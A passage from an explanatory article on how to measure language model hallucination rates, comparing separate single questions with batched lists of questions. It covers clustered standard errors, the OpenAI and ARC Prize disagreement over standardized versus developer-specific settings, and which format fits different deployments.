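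The average of $d_i$ is the interaction. If each question appears in only one list and both models receive the same lists, the tester can treat each list as a cluster and use Miller's formula for the standard error. If questions appear in several lists, the calculation also has to account for the repeated answers to each question.

### Which format is more representative

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over a similar choice. OpenAI recommended comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products, saying these best match real use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. The standard setup shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built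 for it.

Giving every model the same setup can still favor some of them. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some newer features. On a smaller scale, a list of questions may favor models trained on long, structured tasks.

The main advantage of asking each question separately is that it isolates the model's answer from other questions and from anything it made up earlier, which makes errors easier to trace. It also requires fewer arbitrary decisions. A tester who uses lists has to choose their length, their order and which questions go together, and each choice could change the result.

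The extra errors a model makes when asked several questions in one prompt or conversation are an artefact only if the tester wants to know how it handles a single question. In ordinary use, people paste lists into chatbots and ask follow-up questions, and companies batch questions to save money. A model that fills in ten fields of a form from one prompt can invent an entry it would have declined to give if asked about that field alone, and the person who relies on the form still gets the false entry. A test meant to estimate how many false entries such a pipeline will produce has to count these errors.

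But a list of questions isn't always realistic. Few people need the birthdays of ten obscure people, and someone filling in a real form usually needs related facts from a supplied document. A tester who justifies a multi-probe design by its realism should base the length, subjects and order of the questions on actual use.

The best format for comparing models depends on who controls how the questions are sent. In the made-up example, model A is the better choice for a company that can afford to send every question separately, because A's 4% is lower than either of B's rates. If the company has to send lists of ten to save money, B is the better choice, at 7% against A's 12%. The operator of a public chatbot can't choose the format, and would have to find out how often people send lists before deciding which model will hallucinate less.
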